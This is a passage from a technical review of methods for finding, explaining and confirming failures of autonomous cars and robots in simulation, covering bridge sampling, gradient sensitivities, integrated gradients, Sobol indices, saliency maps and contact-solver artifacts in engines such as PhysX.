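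Gradients can push samples toward failure, but counting the failures afterwards would give a badly inflated probability. A gradient step also crowds samples together or spreads them apart, and correcting for that requires second derivatives, which are usually too expensive. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, avoid this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose moves preserve volume. Their method splits the problem into a ladder of easier ones:

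1. It draws scenarios from the prior.
2. It multiplies the density by exp(−β·distance to failure) and increases β just enough that the new distribution still overlaps well with the old one.
3. It resamples the scenarios according to their new weights and moves them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
4. It estimates the ratio between the total weights of the two distributions, using samples from both. A neural network first maps both sets of samples to nearly the same shape, which makes the estimate more precise.
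5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until enough samples fail. The product of the ratios, with a final correction for the samples that are still safe, is the failure probability.

For example, ten steps with a ratio of 0.3 each give a probability of about 6 in a million, but no step requires estimating a probability below 0.3.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator queries, between 50,000 and 100,000 for a full run. The table shows typical errors as a percentage of the true probability, calculated from their mean squared errors. Splitting is a black-box method that repeatedly copies the samples closest to failure.

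| Task | Failure probability | Random sampling | Splitting | Bridge sampling with gradients | The same with neural mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
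| Racing policy A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing policy B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The complete method was the most accurate on every task. Using gradients alone gave mixed results, and on the test function and the second rocket its errors were larger than those of splitting. Sinha and colleagues did not test the neural mapping without gradients, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the gradients contributed. They also counted a query that returned a gradient as one query, although it normally takes longer than a query without one.

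A formal proof showed that the hill-climbing controller succeeds from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest, but the controller occasionally failed when the car had a tiny random starting velocity. The two racing policies, which drive from images, had almost identical average scores (903 and 899), but policy A failed catastrophically more than twice as often as policy B. The racing simulator contains a renderer that provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the simulator's outcomes and differentiated that instead. The estimates depend on the prior. If real wind gusts are stronger than assumed, the rocket will fail more often than even a precise estimate indicates.

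Later work has often tried to avoid simulator gradients. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) replaces the gradients in an earlier, successful method because gradients are often unavailable. *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (2026) compares samplers with and without gradients on a problem where the gradient is known. The gradient version concentrated its samples more tightly around the boundary of failure, mainly when it used few samples at once, but both captured the shape of the failure region.

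Other researchers train a diffusion model to generate failures directly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) evaluates such a model by how many of its samples fail, how well they match the common failures, and how much of the full variety of failures they cover. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) tilts a diffusion model's distribution toward failure, much as bridge sampling tilts the prior. The paper proves that tilting makes failures more frequent only if failures score higher than safe runs on average, so a poor failure objective can make the search worse than random.

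The most realistic test so far also needed no simulator gradients. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning and a diffusion model to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found simulated collisions during merges and cut-ins where random sampling found none.

### Legged, flying and manipulating robots

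Researchers use gradients through the physics to train robot policies, but even in 2025 and 2026 they rarely use them to search for failures of walking, flying or grasping robots. *DiffContact* (2026) describes a 45 kg four-legged robot whose trotting policy took 108 seconds to train with gradients through contact, using a single simulated environment. The policy then worked on the real robot. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) uses a differentiable simulator to adapt a quadrotor's policy to large disturbances within two or three updates. To search for failures, a tester could freeze either policy and differentiate with respect to the pushes, friction or wind instead of its parameters. But *Open-DiffLoco* (2026), which trains walking policies in MJX, warns that noisy gradients frequently cause numerical instability.

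Searches for failures on such robots mostly treat the simulator as a black box. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an adversary trained by reinforcement learning disturbed a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Without a safety filter, the controller stayed safe in only 16% of runs. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched for velocity commands that a Go2 could not follow. Parashar had worked on RADIUM, but the new method uses no simulator gradients. Gradients would have helped little because each command consists of only three numbers.

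The strongest physical evidence comes from tests on robot arms. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) slightly deformed objects until an arm could no longer handle them. The deformation program was differentiable but the simulated rollouts were not, so they kept the shapes that most reduced success in each batch and varied those further. On a real arm, the deformed shapes lowered the success rate from 90% to as low as 22.5%, and fine-tuning the policy on a deformed shape raised the success rate back to as much as 90%.

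*Fail2Progress* (2025) starts from failures that a real robot has already had and generates similar situations for retraining. It uses Stein variational inference, which can approximate distributions with several peaks. This method scored 96.2% for matching the observed failures and produced the most varied actions. A gradient baseline scored 90.4%, but its actions varied less than those in the original training data. Simple rejection sampling scored 89.7%.

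The nearest thing to a gradient-based exception is older work by Dawson and Fan, who repaired a neural network that chose how hard and how high a robot arm should push a bottle to move it aside. On a real arm, the original policy knocked the bottle over and the repaired one did not. Their simulator only checked whether the forces would slide or tip a cylinder on a flat table. This avoided the difficulties of simulating contact, but it also meant the simulator could not have predicted a fall caused by the bottle catching on a bump.

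## Measuring what a failure depends on and which part of the policy caused it

After a search finds a crash, an engineer has to decide what to change. Sensitivity measures how much the outcome would change if one quantity changed slightly. Attribution assigns responsibility for the failure to particular inputs, moments or components. The two can identify different factors. If a car never brakes and hits the car in front, the crash is very sensitive to how hard the front car brakes, but most engineers would blame the rear car's failure to react.

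### Sensitivities from one backward pass

One backward pass gives every sensitivity of a rollout. Let pₜ be the derivative of the failure objective with respect to the state at time t. In the notation of the rollout gradient, and for an objective that depends only on the final state, the pass works from the last step to the first:

pₜ = pₜ₊₁·(∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)·(∂π/∂o)·(∂R/∂x))

The other sensitivities follow from p:

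- For the action at time t, the sensitivity is aₜ = pₜ₊₁·(∂f/∂u).
- For a physical constant m, such as friction or mass, it is the sum over all steps of pₜ₊₁·(∂f/∂m).
- For the policy's weights θ, it is the sum over all steps of aₜ·(∂π/∂θ).

Each time step adds one term to the last sum, so the terms show when a weight mattered. In the car-following example, the only weight is k:

| Time (s) | Effect of 1 m/s² more lead braking | Effect of 1 m/s² more policy braking | Contribution to the derivative for k |
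|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 m | +1.5 m | 1.5 × 0 = 0 |
| 1 | −1 m | +1 m | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy's extra braking has the largest effect at 0 s, but all of k's influence comes from the braking at 1 s.

The policy contributes the +0.5 m along the indirect path, which offsets a quarter of the harm from the direct path. The +4 for k means that a stronger reaction would offset more.

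An action's sensitivity depends on what the policy does afterwards. The sensitivity of +1.5 m at 0 s accounts for the policy braking less at 1 s because the closing speed is lower by then. If the later actions were frozen, it would be +2 m. The recursion in *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has no policy term, so it corresponds to frozen actions. Testers should state which version they report.

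To include the road surface, suppose the car achieves only a fraction e of the braking the policy commands. At e = 1, the derivative with respect to e is +2 m, so losing 10% of the braking reduces the margin by 0.2 m.

The same pass can measure the effect of a component inside the policy. Suppose a perception network estimates the closing speed and the policy brakes at k times the estimate. Each 1 m/s of underestimation at 1 s then reduces the gap by 0.5 m. The simulator has the true closing speed, so the tester can multiply this sensitivity by the network's actual error. If the network estimates 3 m/s instead of 4, the perception error accounts for 0.5 m of lost gap.

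### Units and plausible ranges

Raw derivatives can't be ranked, because they have different units. Measuring the lead car's braking in km/h per second instead of m/s² changes its derivative from −1.5 to −0.42, although nothing about the traffic has changed. The usual remedy is to multiply each derivative by a plausible change in its parameter:

| Parameter | Derivative | Plausible change | Effect on the final gap |
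|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | +1 | 3 m | 3 m |
| First lead braking, b₀ | −1.5 | 1 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| Second lead braking, b₁ | −1 | 1 m/s² | 1 m |
| Reaction strength, k | +4 | 0.05 | 0.2 m |

With these ranges, k falls from first place to last. The ranges have to come from outside the simulator, for example traffic recordings, manufacturing tolerances or the prior over scenarios. The effects of parameters that vary together have to be calculated jointly. For example, a driver who brakes 1 m/s² harder in the first second probably does so in the next one too, which results in a loss of 2.5 m.

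Network weights have no natural range. In a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, x), an engineer can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing the policy. Doing so halves the derivatives for the incoming weights and doubles those for the outgoing weights, so ranking single weights by derivative is arbitrary. Multiplying each derivative by its weight removes this problem. Ranking whole components by the quantities they pass to each other, such as the estimated closing speed, is usually more informative.

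### A cause with a derivative of zero

Now suppose the policy brakes only when the closing speed is at least c. This is a reasonable design because it keeps the car from braking at every slight change. The rest of the example stays the same, so the closing speed at 1 s is 4 m/s.

| Threshold c | Policy braking at 1 s | Final gap | Derivative for b₀ | Derivative for k | Derivative for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
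| 3.9 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2 m | −1.5 | +4 | 0 |
| 4.1 m/s | 0 | 0 m (contact) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold c by 0.2 m/s turns a 2 m gap into contact, yet the derivative with respect to c is zero both before and after the change. At c = 4.1 m/s, the derivative with respect to k is also zero because the policy never uses k. An engineer who looked only at the gradient of the crash would conclude that the policy's settings were irrelevant and that the lead car's braking caused the crash.

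The derivative for b₀ is also misleading. It predicts that harder braking by the lead car makes the crash worse. But if b₀ rises from 4 to 4.2, the closing speed passes the threshold, the policy brakes, and the run ends with 1.7 m to spare.

A local derivative can therefore miss the cause of a failure completely, even if automatic differentiation computes it correctly. Averaging over noise, as in the zeroth-order estimate, reveals the threshold if the noise is large enough. For example, noise in c with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s gives a slope of about −4.8 m per m/s at c = 4.1 m/s. Driving software contains many such switches, for example when it confirms a detected object or chooses a lane.

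### Adding up gradients along a path

A derivative can also be zero because an effect has leveled off. Suppose the follower's brakes normally deliver up to 8 m/s² but have failed completely. The failure causes a loss of 2 m, because the policy needed 2 m/s² of braking at 1 s. With working brakes, the derivative for the braking limit is zero because the car can brake harder than it needs to. With failed brakes, the derivative is +1, and multiplying it by the missing 8 m/s² gives 8 m, four times the true loss.

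Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the derivative along a straight line between two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to explain a neural network's predictions. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to parameter i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂J/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

In the brake example, the derivative is 1 when the limit is between 0 and 2, and 0 when it is between 2 and 8. The average derivative is 0.25, and multiplying it by 8 gives the correct 2 m.

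With one parameter, two rollouts would have given the same answer. The method is useful when there are many parameters, because its attributions add up to the total change in the outcome, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calls per explanation. In a simulator, each call requires a rollout and a backward pass, but the number of calls doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

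The attributions from integrated gradients depend on the baseline. For the policy without a threshold, one baseline is a run in which the lead car doesn't brake and the policy doesn't react (b₀ = b₁ = k = 0). The final gap is 10 m in that run and 2 m in the actual run. Integrated gradients assign −7 m to b₀, −2 m to b₁ and +1 m to k, which add up to −8 m. But switching off the policy's reaction in the actual run reduces the final gap by 2 m, not 1 m. The reaction increases the gap only if the lead car brakes, so the method splits that 2 m equally between k and b₀. If the baseline already has k = 0.5, k gets no credit.

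Integrated gradients give the wrong total when the outcome jumps. With the threshold fixed at 3.9 and k at 0.5, the gap shrinks by 8 m as the lead car's braking grows from zero to (4, 2). Integrated gradients assign −7.95 m to b₀ and −2 m to b₁, a total of −9.95 m. The 1.95 m difference is the jump when the policy starts to brake. Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote that completeness requires a continuous function. Testers can easily check for this problem, because a mismatch between the total and the actual change that persists with finer steps along the line means that the gradients have missed a jump.

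Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, correct the sum by crediting each jump to the variable that crosses the boundary. They developed the method for credit scoring, where models often contain decision trees. In the car example, b₀ crosses the boundary, so its attribution becomes −7.95 + 1.95 = −6 m and the total is correct. But the attribution depends on which variables the tester chose to vary. If the line instead keeps the lead car's braking fixed and raises c from 3.9 to 4.1, the method credits the whole jump to c. If both change, the boundary is diagonal, and the uniqueness proof, which covers only boundaries perpendicular to an axis, does not apply.

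An engineer can't rely on even a complete attribution to decide what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that a feature that doesn't interact with others gets the same attribution as it would alone. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, the paper proves that such attributions can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the output changes near a given input, so raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output.

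In the crash at c = 4.1, for example, b₀ gets an attribution of −8 m from the baseline without lead braking, yet raising b₀ slightly prevents the crash. The attribution covers the whole path from the baseline, and most of that path is irrelevant to the situation just before the collision. Bilodeau and colleagues find that the plain gradient is more reliable for very small changes and repeated model runs are more reliable for larger ones.

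### Global sensitivity

A global analysis varies all the parameters over their plausible ranges and asks how much of the variation in the outcome each one explains. Changing one factor at a time isn't enough, because it neglects joint effects, as *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) points out. Sobol indices include them. For independent parameters, each has two indices:

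first-order index = Var(E[J | xᵢ]) / Var(J)

total index = E[Var(J | all parameters except xᵢ)] / Var(J)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that xᵢ explains alone. The total index adds every interaction that involves xᵢ.

In the threshold example, let c vary uniformly between 3.5 and 4.5 and k between 0.4 and 0.6, with the lead car braking at (4, 2) as before. The policy then brakes in half of the runs.

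| | Reaction strength k | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at k = 0.5, c = 3.9 | +4 | 0 |
| First-order index | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Total index | 2.6% | 98.7% |

The indices identify the cause that the gradient missed, but they also depend on the ranges over which the parameters vary. If c varied only between 3.0 and 3.9, the policy would always brake, c would have an index of zero, and k would account for all the variation in the outcome. The indices also describe a population of runs, so they can't show what caused a particular crash. They have no sign, so they don't show whether increasing a parameter raises or lowers the outcome, and *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) therefore adds plots of how the outcome changes with each parameter.

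The main obstacle is the number of model runs, which is N·(d + 2) for d parameters under the standard sampling scheme. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026) uses N = 8,192, which takes little compute because its model of the wireless network is a formula. With the same N, the highway task in *RADIUM* would need about 180,000 rollouts for its 20 scenario parameters, or 35 hours on one machine. The drone task, with 1,280 parameters, would need 10.5 million.

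Many analysts fit a fast surrogate model and compute the indices from that. The rover study trained its surrogate on 2,000 simulated designs and then drew 40,000 samples from it. *GAS* (2022) fits polynomials to autonomous-vehicle systems that contain neural perception. However, a smooth surrogate may blur the threshold the tester is trying to find.

Gradients offer another shortcut. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, study the bound

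total index ≤ C × (average squared derivative) / Var(J)

where C depends only on the parameter's distribution. For a uniform distribution, C is the squared width of the range divided by π². Each rollout with a backward pass contributes to the averages for all the parameters at once, so the tester can cheaply discard those with a bound below, say, 5%. A later method from Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions*, also uses gradients to fit the surrogate itself.

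For k, the bound is 3.2%, close to the true total index of 2.6%. For c, the derivative is zero in almost every run, so the formula gives 0% for a parameter with a true index of 98.7%. The theorem excludes functions with jumps, so this result doesn't contradict it. But a tester who applied it to this policy would discard c, the cause of the crash, in the first round of screening.

### Changing one thing and running again

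The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and repeat the rollout. If the tester restores c to 3.9, the gap returns to 2 m. Reruns can also show when the policy could still have avoided the failure. Forcing the car to brake at 2 m/s² at 1 s prevents the crash, but forcing the same braking at 2 s doesn't change the final gap, so the policy could last have prevented the crash at 1 s.

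To test a component, the tester can replace its output with the correct value. Suppose c is 3.9 and the perception network estimates a closing speed of 3.8 instead of 4. The policy doesn't brake and the cars touch. Supplying the true speed restores the 2 m gap, so the perception error was necessary for the crash. The derivative in the run with the true speed would have predicted a loss of only 0.1 m. (Lowering the threshold to 3.7 would also have prevented the crash, so the rerun doesn't show that perception is the only thing worth fixing.)

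A test of one change has to keep everything else the same, including the random numbers behind gusts and sensor noise. Any difference in the outcome then comes from the change, as *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains for altered actions. This is easy in a simulator that records its random seeds, but nobody can repeat the same gust on a real road.

Rerunning a failure with one change at a time can be misleading when there are two faults. If the threshold is too high and the brakes have also failed, correcting either fault alone leaves the final gap at zero, while correcting both restores it to 2 m. A tester can average each correction's benefit over every order of making the corrections. This average is called the Shapley value, and here it is 1 m for each fault. With n candidate faults there are 2ⁿ combinations, so this method is practical only for a short list.

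Developers of language-model agents use similar reruns. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that replaces a step in a failed run with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds. It also describes a method that uses Shapley values to detect redundant causes.

Gradients can help choose which candidates to rerun when there are thousands. But a shortlist based only on gradients would omit the threshold c, so the tester should add the policy's discrete decisions to the list, whatever their derivatives.

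### Saliency maps

A saliency map colors the parts of an image according to how strongly they influence a network's output. One common version uses the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which is the factor ∂π/∂o in the rollout gradient. This derivative shows which pixels would change the action, but not whether the action affected the outcome. With a differentiable simulator, the tester can multiply it by the action's sensitivity aₜ, so that pixels get little weight at moments when steering or braking has little effect on the crash.

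Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain policies trained by reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers. In 40 of the claims, the researchers inferred from the map what the policy had learned, but only 3 of the 46 had further experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses on two Atari games by changing the game's state instead of the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that policies learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel was salient, but when they shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency did not consistently follow the tunnel, so it also depended on the tunnel's location.

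In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Altering the score reduced the policy's performance by varying amounts, but the score's saliency stayed much the same over time. Changes in performance and saliency were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27. The third hypothesis was that the policy attends to nearby enemies, but moving enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

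The evidence shows that a plausible saliency map only weakly supports a claim about what a policy has learned. It covers one training algorithm and two simple, deterministic games, so it doesn't establish that every saliency map misleads. The rerun matters because, in the score experiment, only changing the score revealed how much the policy relied on it.

### Explaining failures in 2025 and 2026

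In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain a policy's successes and failures from many perturbed runs. They add a small random shift to every action, record the total reward, and fit a simplified model with a single cause built from the states and actions. The fitted model shows which values at which times go with high or low reward, and which shifts would help.

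One policy for swinging up a pendulum did better clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is symmetric. Another let the pendulum tip over at the top, and according to the model, more torque in the negative direction would prevent this. For a simulated table tennis robot, rewards tended to be low when the arm swung forward too early. The model also identified balls near the net or the outer edge of the table as difficult, which matched the positions of 400 missed balls.

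These perturbations work much like a zeroth-order estimate. A differentiable simulator could compute each action's local effect directly, though Kekić and colleagues did not use one. They checked their method against known answers only on ten synthetic causal models, where it recovered the correct solutions, but those models had the structure their theory assumes. The pendulum and table-tennis explanations agree with what the policies did, but nobody had planted a fault to test whether the method would find it.

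SPHINX, the system from Do and colleagues, explains a driving policy's failures in order to generate better training scenarios. It works in several stages:

1. A concept explainer splits the policy's internal activity into visual concepts and marks the image regions that correspond to the most important ones.
2. The program scores each frame by how much of the marked area is irrelevant to driving, how uncertain the policy's commands are, and how abruptly they change.
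3. A vision-language model examines the frames around the highest scores, labels the behavior reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and writes a diagnosis.
4. A language model turns the diagnosis into new scenarios for retraining.

None of this needs gradients from the simulator, BeamNG, which doesn't provide them. Across five types of dangerous scenario, retraining on the generated scenarios raised the average success rate of four driving policies from 22–37% to 86–93%. Retraining on scenarios from two other generators raised it to 42–54% (ChatScene) and 58–70% (LLM-Attacker).

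The large improvement doesn't establish that the diagnoses were correct, because the scenarios might have helped simply by being varied or well made. A comparison with scenarios based on shuffled diagnoses would separate the two explanations, but Do and colleagues don't report one. In their main case study, the diagnosis is that the policy oscillates before it hits a wrong-way driver, but in the five frames they show, its steering stays within 0.005 of zero until the last one.

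A more direct test of the concept maps used one sequence of 13 frames. Covering the marked regions clearly changed the steering, especially early in the sequence, while covering the same number of random patches left it almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the policy used the marked regions in that sequence. It doesn't show that the regions caused a crash, because the test measured steering commands, not the outcome of a new drive.

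In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose explaining a recurring behavior instead of a single crash. They express the behavior as a number, such as the policy's average probability of speeding up over a fixed set of observations where another car is close. Because the observations are fixed, the number depends only on the policy network, and computing its gradient with respect to the weights needs no rollout. Using probabilities also avoids the zero derivatives of discrete choices like changing lanes.

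Their example combines six highway situations in which the policy's choice led to a crash two steps later. They suggest tracing such a behavior to its origin in training by taking the dot product of the behavior's gradient and the training gradient of each recorded experience. A positive result would mean that the experience pushed the policy toward the behavior. But this covers only one round of training and doesn't account for how that round changed the experiences collected later.

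Rachum and colleagues also built HighJax, a JAX rewrite of a popular highway simulator, so that others can test explanation methods on it. They have not implemented any themselves. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), explanations that show a similar situation in which the policy would have acted differently have so far been applied only to simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

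### Testing an attribution against a known cause

Very few studies check an attribution computed through a simulator against a known cause. In none of the studies above did researchers plant a fault in a learned policy and test whether gradients through the simulator identify it. The main applications in Newbury and colleagues' review of differentiable simulators are fitting models to data and optimizing motions, policies and robot designs, not explaining failures. Support for gradient-based attribution of policy failures therefore comes mostly from mathematics and from tests of neural networks outside a simulator.

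Such a test would not be hard to build, because it could use the same kind of planted faults as a test of a search method. A developer could bias a working policy's distance estimate or delay its reaction, then collect the crashes that disappear when the fault is removed. Each attribution method would rank the same list of components without information about which one is faulty, and would be scored on how often it ranked the faulty one first. The faults should include a raised threshold like c, since a test with only smooth faults would make plain gradients look more reliable than they are.

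## Confirming that a simulated failure is real

When a search finds a crash, the simulator may have caused it rather than the policy. Searching makes this more likely than it is in ordinary testing. Developers don't have this uncertainty about faults they planted in the policy.

### Why a search finds the simulator's errors

Suppose a scenario's simulated danger is its real danger plus an error, and the real danger and error vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For a random scenario, the error is zero on average. But the most dangerous-looking of 1,000 scenarios scores about 4.6, and on average half of that is error. If a score above 4 counts as a failure, this scenario fails in simulation, but the real danger exceeds 4 in only about 1% of such cases. Longer searches select larger errors, so the highest score among a million scenarios is about 6.9, of which about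 3.4 is error.

A gradient search increases the same sum. It can also follow tiny errors that change quickly, because a gradient measures slope rather than size.

As policies improve, false failures make up a larger share of simulated failures. If a policy really fails in 1 of 100,000 scenarios and the simulator produces a false failure in 1 of 10,000, about ten of every eleven simulated failures are false.

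Learned world models have the same problem once a search leaves their training data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between real performance and performance inside a world model on four tasks, but the 20 starting positions for each task came from the model's training distribution. The errors can also hide failures. Hickok (2026) points out in *SO-101 Bench* that released world models often predict success for runs that failed in reality.

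### Known gaps

Testers know some of a simulator's errors in advance because they come from deliberate simplifications. Each can produce a false failure or hide a real one:

| Simplification | False failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tires never slip | Another car swerves harder than real tires allow | The tested car escapes with an equally impossible swerve |
| Traffic replays a recording | A car behind drives into the tested car when it brakes | No driver ever reacts badly to the tested car |
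| Contact is soft | A foot that should stick slips slowly | A hard knock becomes a gentle push |
| Sensors are simplified | A rendering error hides a pedestrian | Glare and dirt never blind the camera |

Tire slip is the easiest to check. In the bicycle model, a car's sideways acceleration is v²·tan δ/L. At 20 m/s, with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and the wheels turned by 5 degrees, that is 12.5 m/s². Tires with a friction coefficient μ of 0.8 can deliver only about 7.8 m/s², for braking and turning together. A tester can therefore check whether

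√(a² + (v²·tan δ/L)²) ≤ μ·g

holds for every car at every step, without running another simulation.

Simulated traffic is often unreactive. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular simulators, including CARLA, typically replay recorded motion or move other vehicles by simple rules. Gaps between simulated and real sensing are harder to measure without hardware. For example, the textures that misled a small robot car when edited into its camera feed had no clear effect when shown on a monitor beside the track.

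### How the contact solver changes behavior

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, reprogrammed the main contact models in one common framework, so that differences in the results would come from the contact models and solvers rather than from other parts of the engines. An exact simulation would obey three laws. Bodies that are moving apart exert no force on each other, the friction limit is the same in every direction, and friction on a sliding body directly opposes the sliding. Most engines give up at least one of these to make the equations easier to solve:

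| Contact model | Engines | No force when separating | Equal friction limit | Friction opposes sliding | Simulated sliding cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | yes | no | no | drifts sideways |
| Convex relaxation | MuJoCo, Drake | no | yes | yes | bounces slightly |
| RaiSim's own model | RaiSim | yes | yes | no | loses too little energy |
| Full nonlinear conditions | few | yes | yes | yes | matches the theory |

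With convex relaxation, a sliding body hovers at a height of about the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. For a 10 ms step, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, the height is 5 mm. A shorter step reduces this error in proportion, but it doesn't fix the errors from a solver that stops before converging. When Le Lidec and colleagues placed a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, the solvers that update one contact at a time did not converge, and the motion became unrealistic.

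They also had a conventional controller walk a simulated four-legged robot forward. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly affected the robot's speed. On ground with 10 cm bumps and a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds under different contact models soon diverged. A search for falls will usually lead to slippery, uneven ground, where the results depend most on the contact model.

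The walking test used no real robot, and even the full model sometimes broke the contact laws because its solver ran out of iterations. The test therefore shows that the choice of engine matters, but not which engine is right. Le Lidec and colleagues left the effect on gradients to later work. According to *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), no one has yet measured how contact models, time steps and solver settings affect the ranking of policies.

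### A can thrown out of its basket

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a class of robot failures to a single number in PhysX. In one run, the policy LingBot-VA put a can into a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

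The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection, which gave wrong results for the small triangles that make up thin walls. In a typical case, PhysX calculated that the can and the basket overlapped by 21.5 mm when they were 15 mm apart. It then removed the whole overlap in one step.

Even without a search for failures in these tests, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five container tasks contained such an artifact, compared with 12 of 146 on the other 45 tasks.

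An artifact in a failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore recorded the robot's commands and replayed each run exactly, changing one solver setting 0.1 seconds before the artifact. When they limited how fast PhysX could push the object out of an overlap, 21 of the 40 failures became successes. But 10 of 19 successes with an artifact became failures, so the false contacts had also been hiding failures. The same limit changed none of the 133 runs without artifacts that they used as a control. (The replayed commands can't respond to the can's new motion, so these reruns don't show what the policy would have done next.)

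Zhou and colleagues then replaced the threshold with the much smaller one from a later PhysX version. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, up from 89, and the number of runs with artifacts fell from 12 to zero. The repair also changed the ranking of five policies to match their ranking on a real robot. However, the gap between LingBot-VA and HyVLA, which had ranked first before the repair, was within sampling noise.

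Raising the solver's accuracy would not have fixed the problem. In a test without a robot, more solver iterations nearly doubled the can's speed as it left the basket, from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s. A shorter time step could have a similar effect, because removing 21.5 mm of overlap in 4 ms takes 5.4 m/s, while removing it in 2 ms takes 10.8 m/s. When a motion is physically real, its simulated speed settles on one value as the time step shrinks, so a speed that keeps growing suggests an artifact.

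### Checking a failure, from cheap to expensive

**Testers should rerun a simulated failure with the exact rule and a finer time step.** The search in the car-following example ended at a collision, with the lead car braking at 4.92 and then 2.62 m/s². That simulator holds the closing speed constant for a whole second at a time. With very short physics steps, and the policy still updating its braking once a second, the final gap is −1.27 m if the lead car stops braking after two seconds, so the crash is not an artifact of the time step. The coarse simulation can also miss crashes. When the lead car brakes at 4.5 and then 2.3 m/s², the coarse simulation leaves a gap of 0.95 m, but the finer one ends in a collision. Testers should therefore rerun some near misses too.

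Many gradient searches stop as soon as the policy fails, so they tend to return slight failures. A 5 cm overlap in simulation doesn't confirm a collision if the engine misplaces the robot by about 20 cm, as Ostrich did on a real pallet. The tester can continue the search until the violation is larger than the simulator's known error.

A simulated failure can be checked in a second, more detailed simulator. Replaying the recorded actions there tests whether the motion is the same, and letting the policy act again tests whether the policy still fails. For driving, the second simulator should at least model tire forces.

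The second engine also has to be independent of the first. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replayed a real robot's commands in MuJoCo, Newton and PhysX and compared the simulated objects' motion with the recordings. Newton used MuJoCo Warp as its solver, which treats contact the same way as MuJoCo, so agreement between those two is little evidence that the contact model is right. PhysX provided the independent comparison. Even when two engines are independent, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in its basket, PhysX threw it out in 91% of them and MuJoCo in 5%, but it took an inspection of PhysX's collision code to determine which engine was wrong.

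**Vary the uncertain parameters.** Nobody knows the exact friction, mass or actuator delay of the real system. The tester can draw them from plausible ranges, rerun the scenario many times, and report how often the policy still fails. A backward pass gives a quick forecast. If the parameters mᵢ are independent with uncertainties σᵢ, the failure objective J is uncertain by roughly

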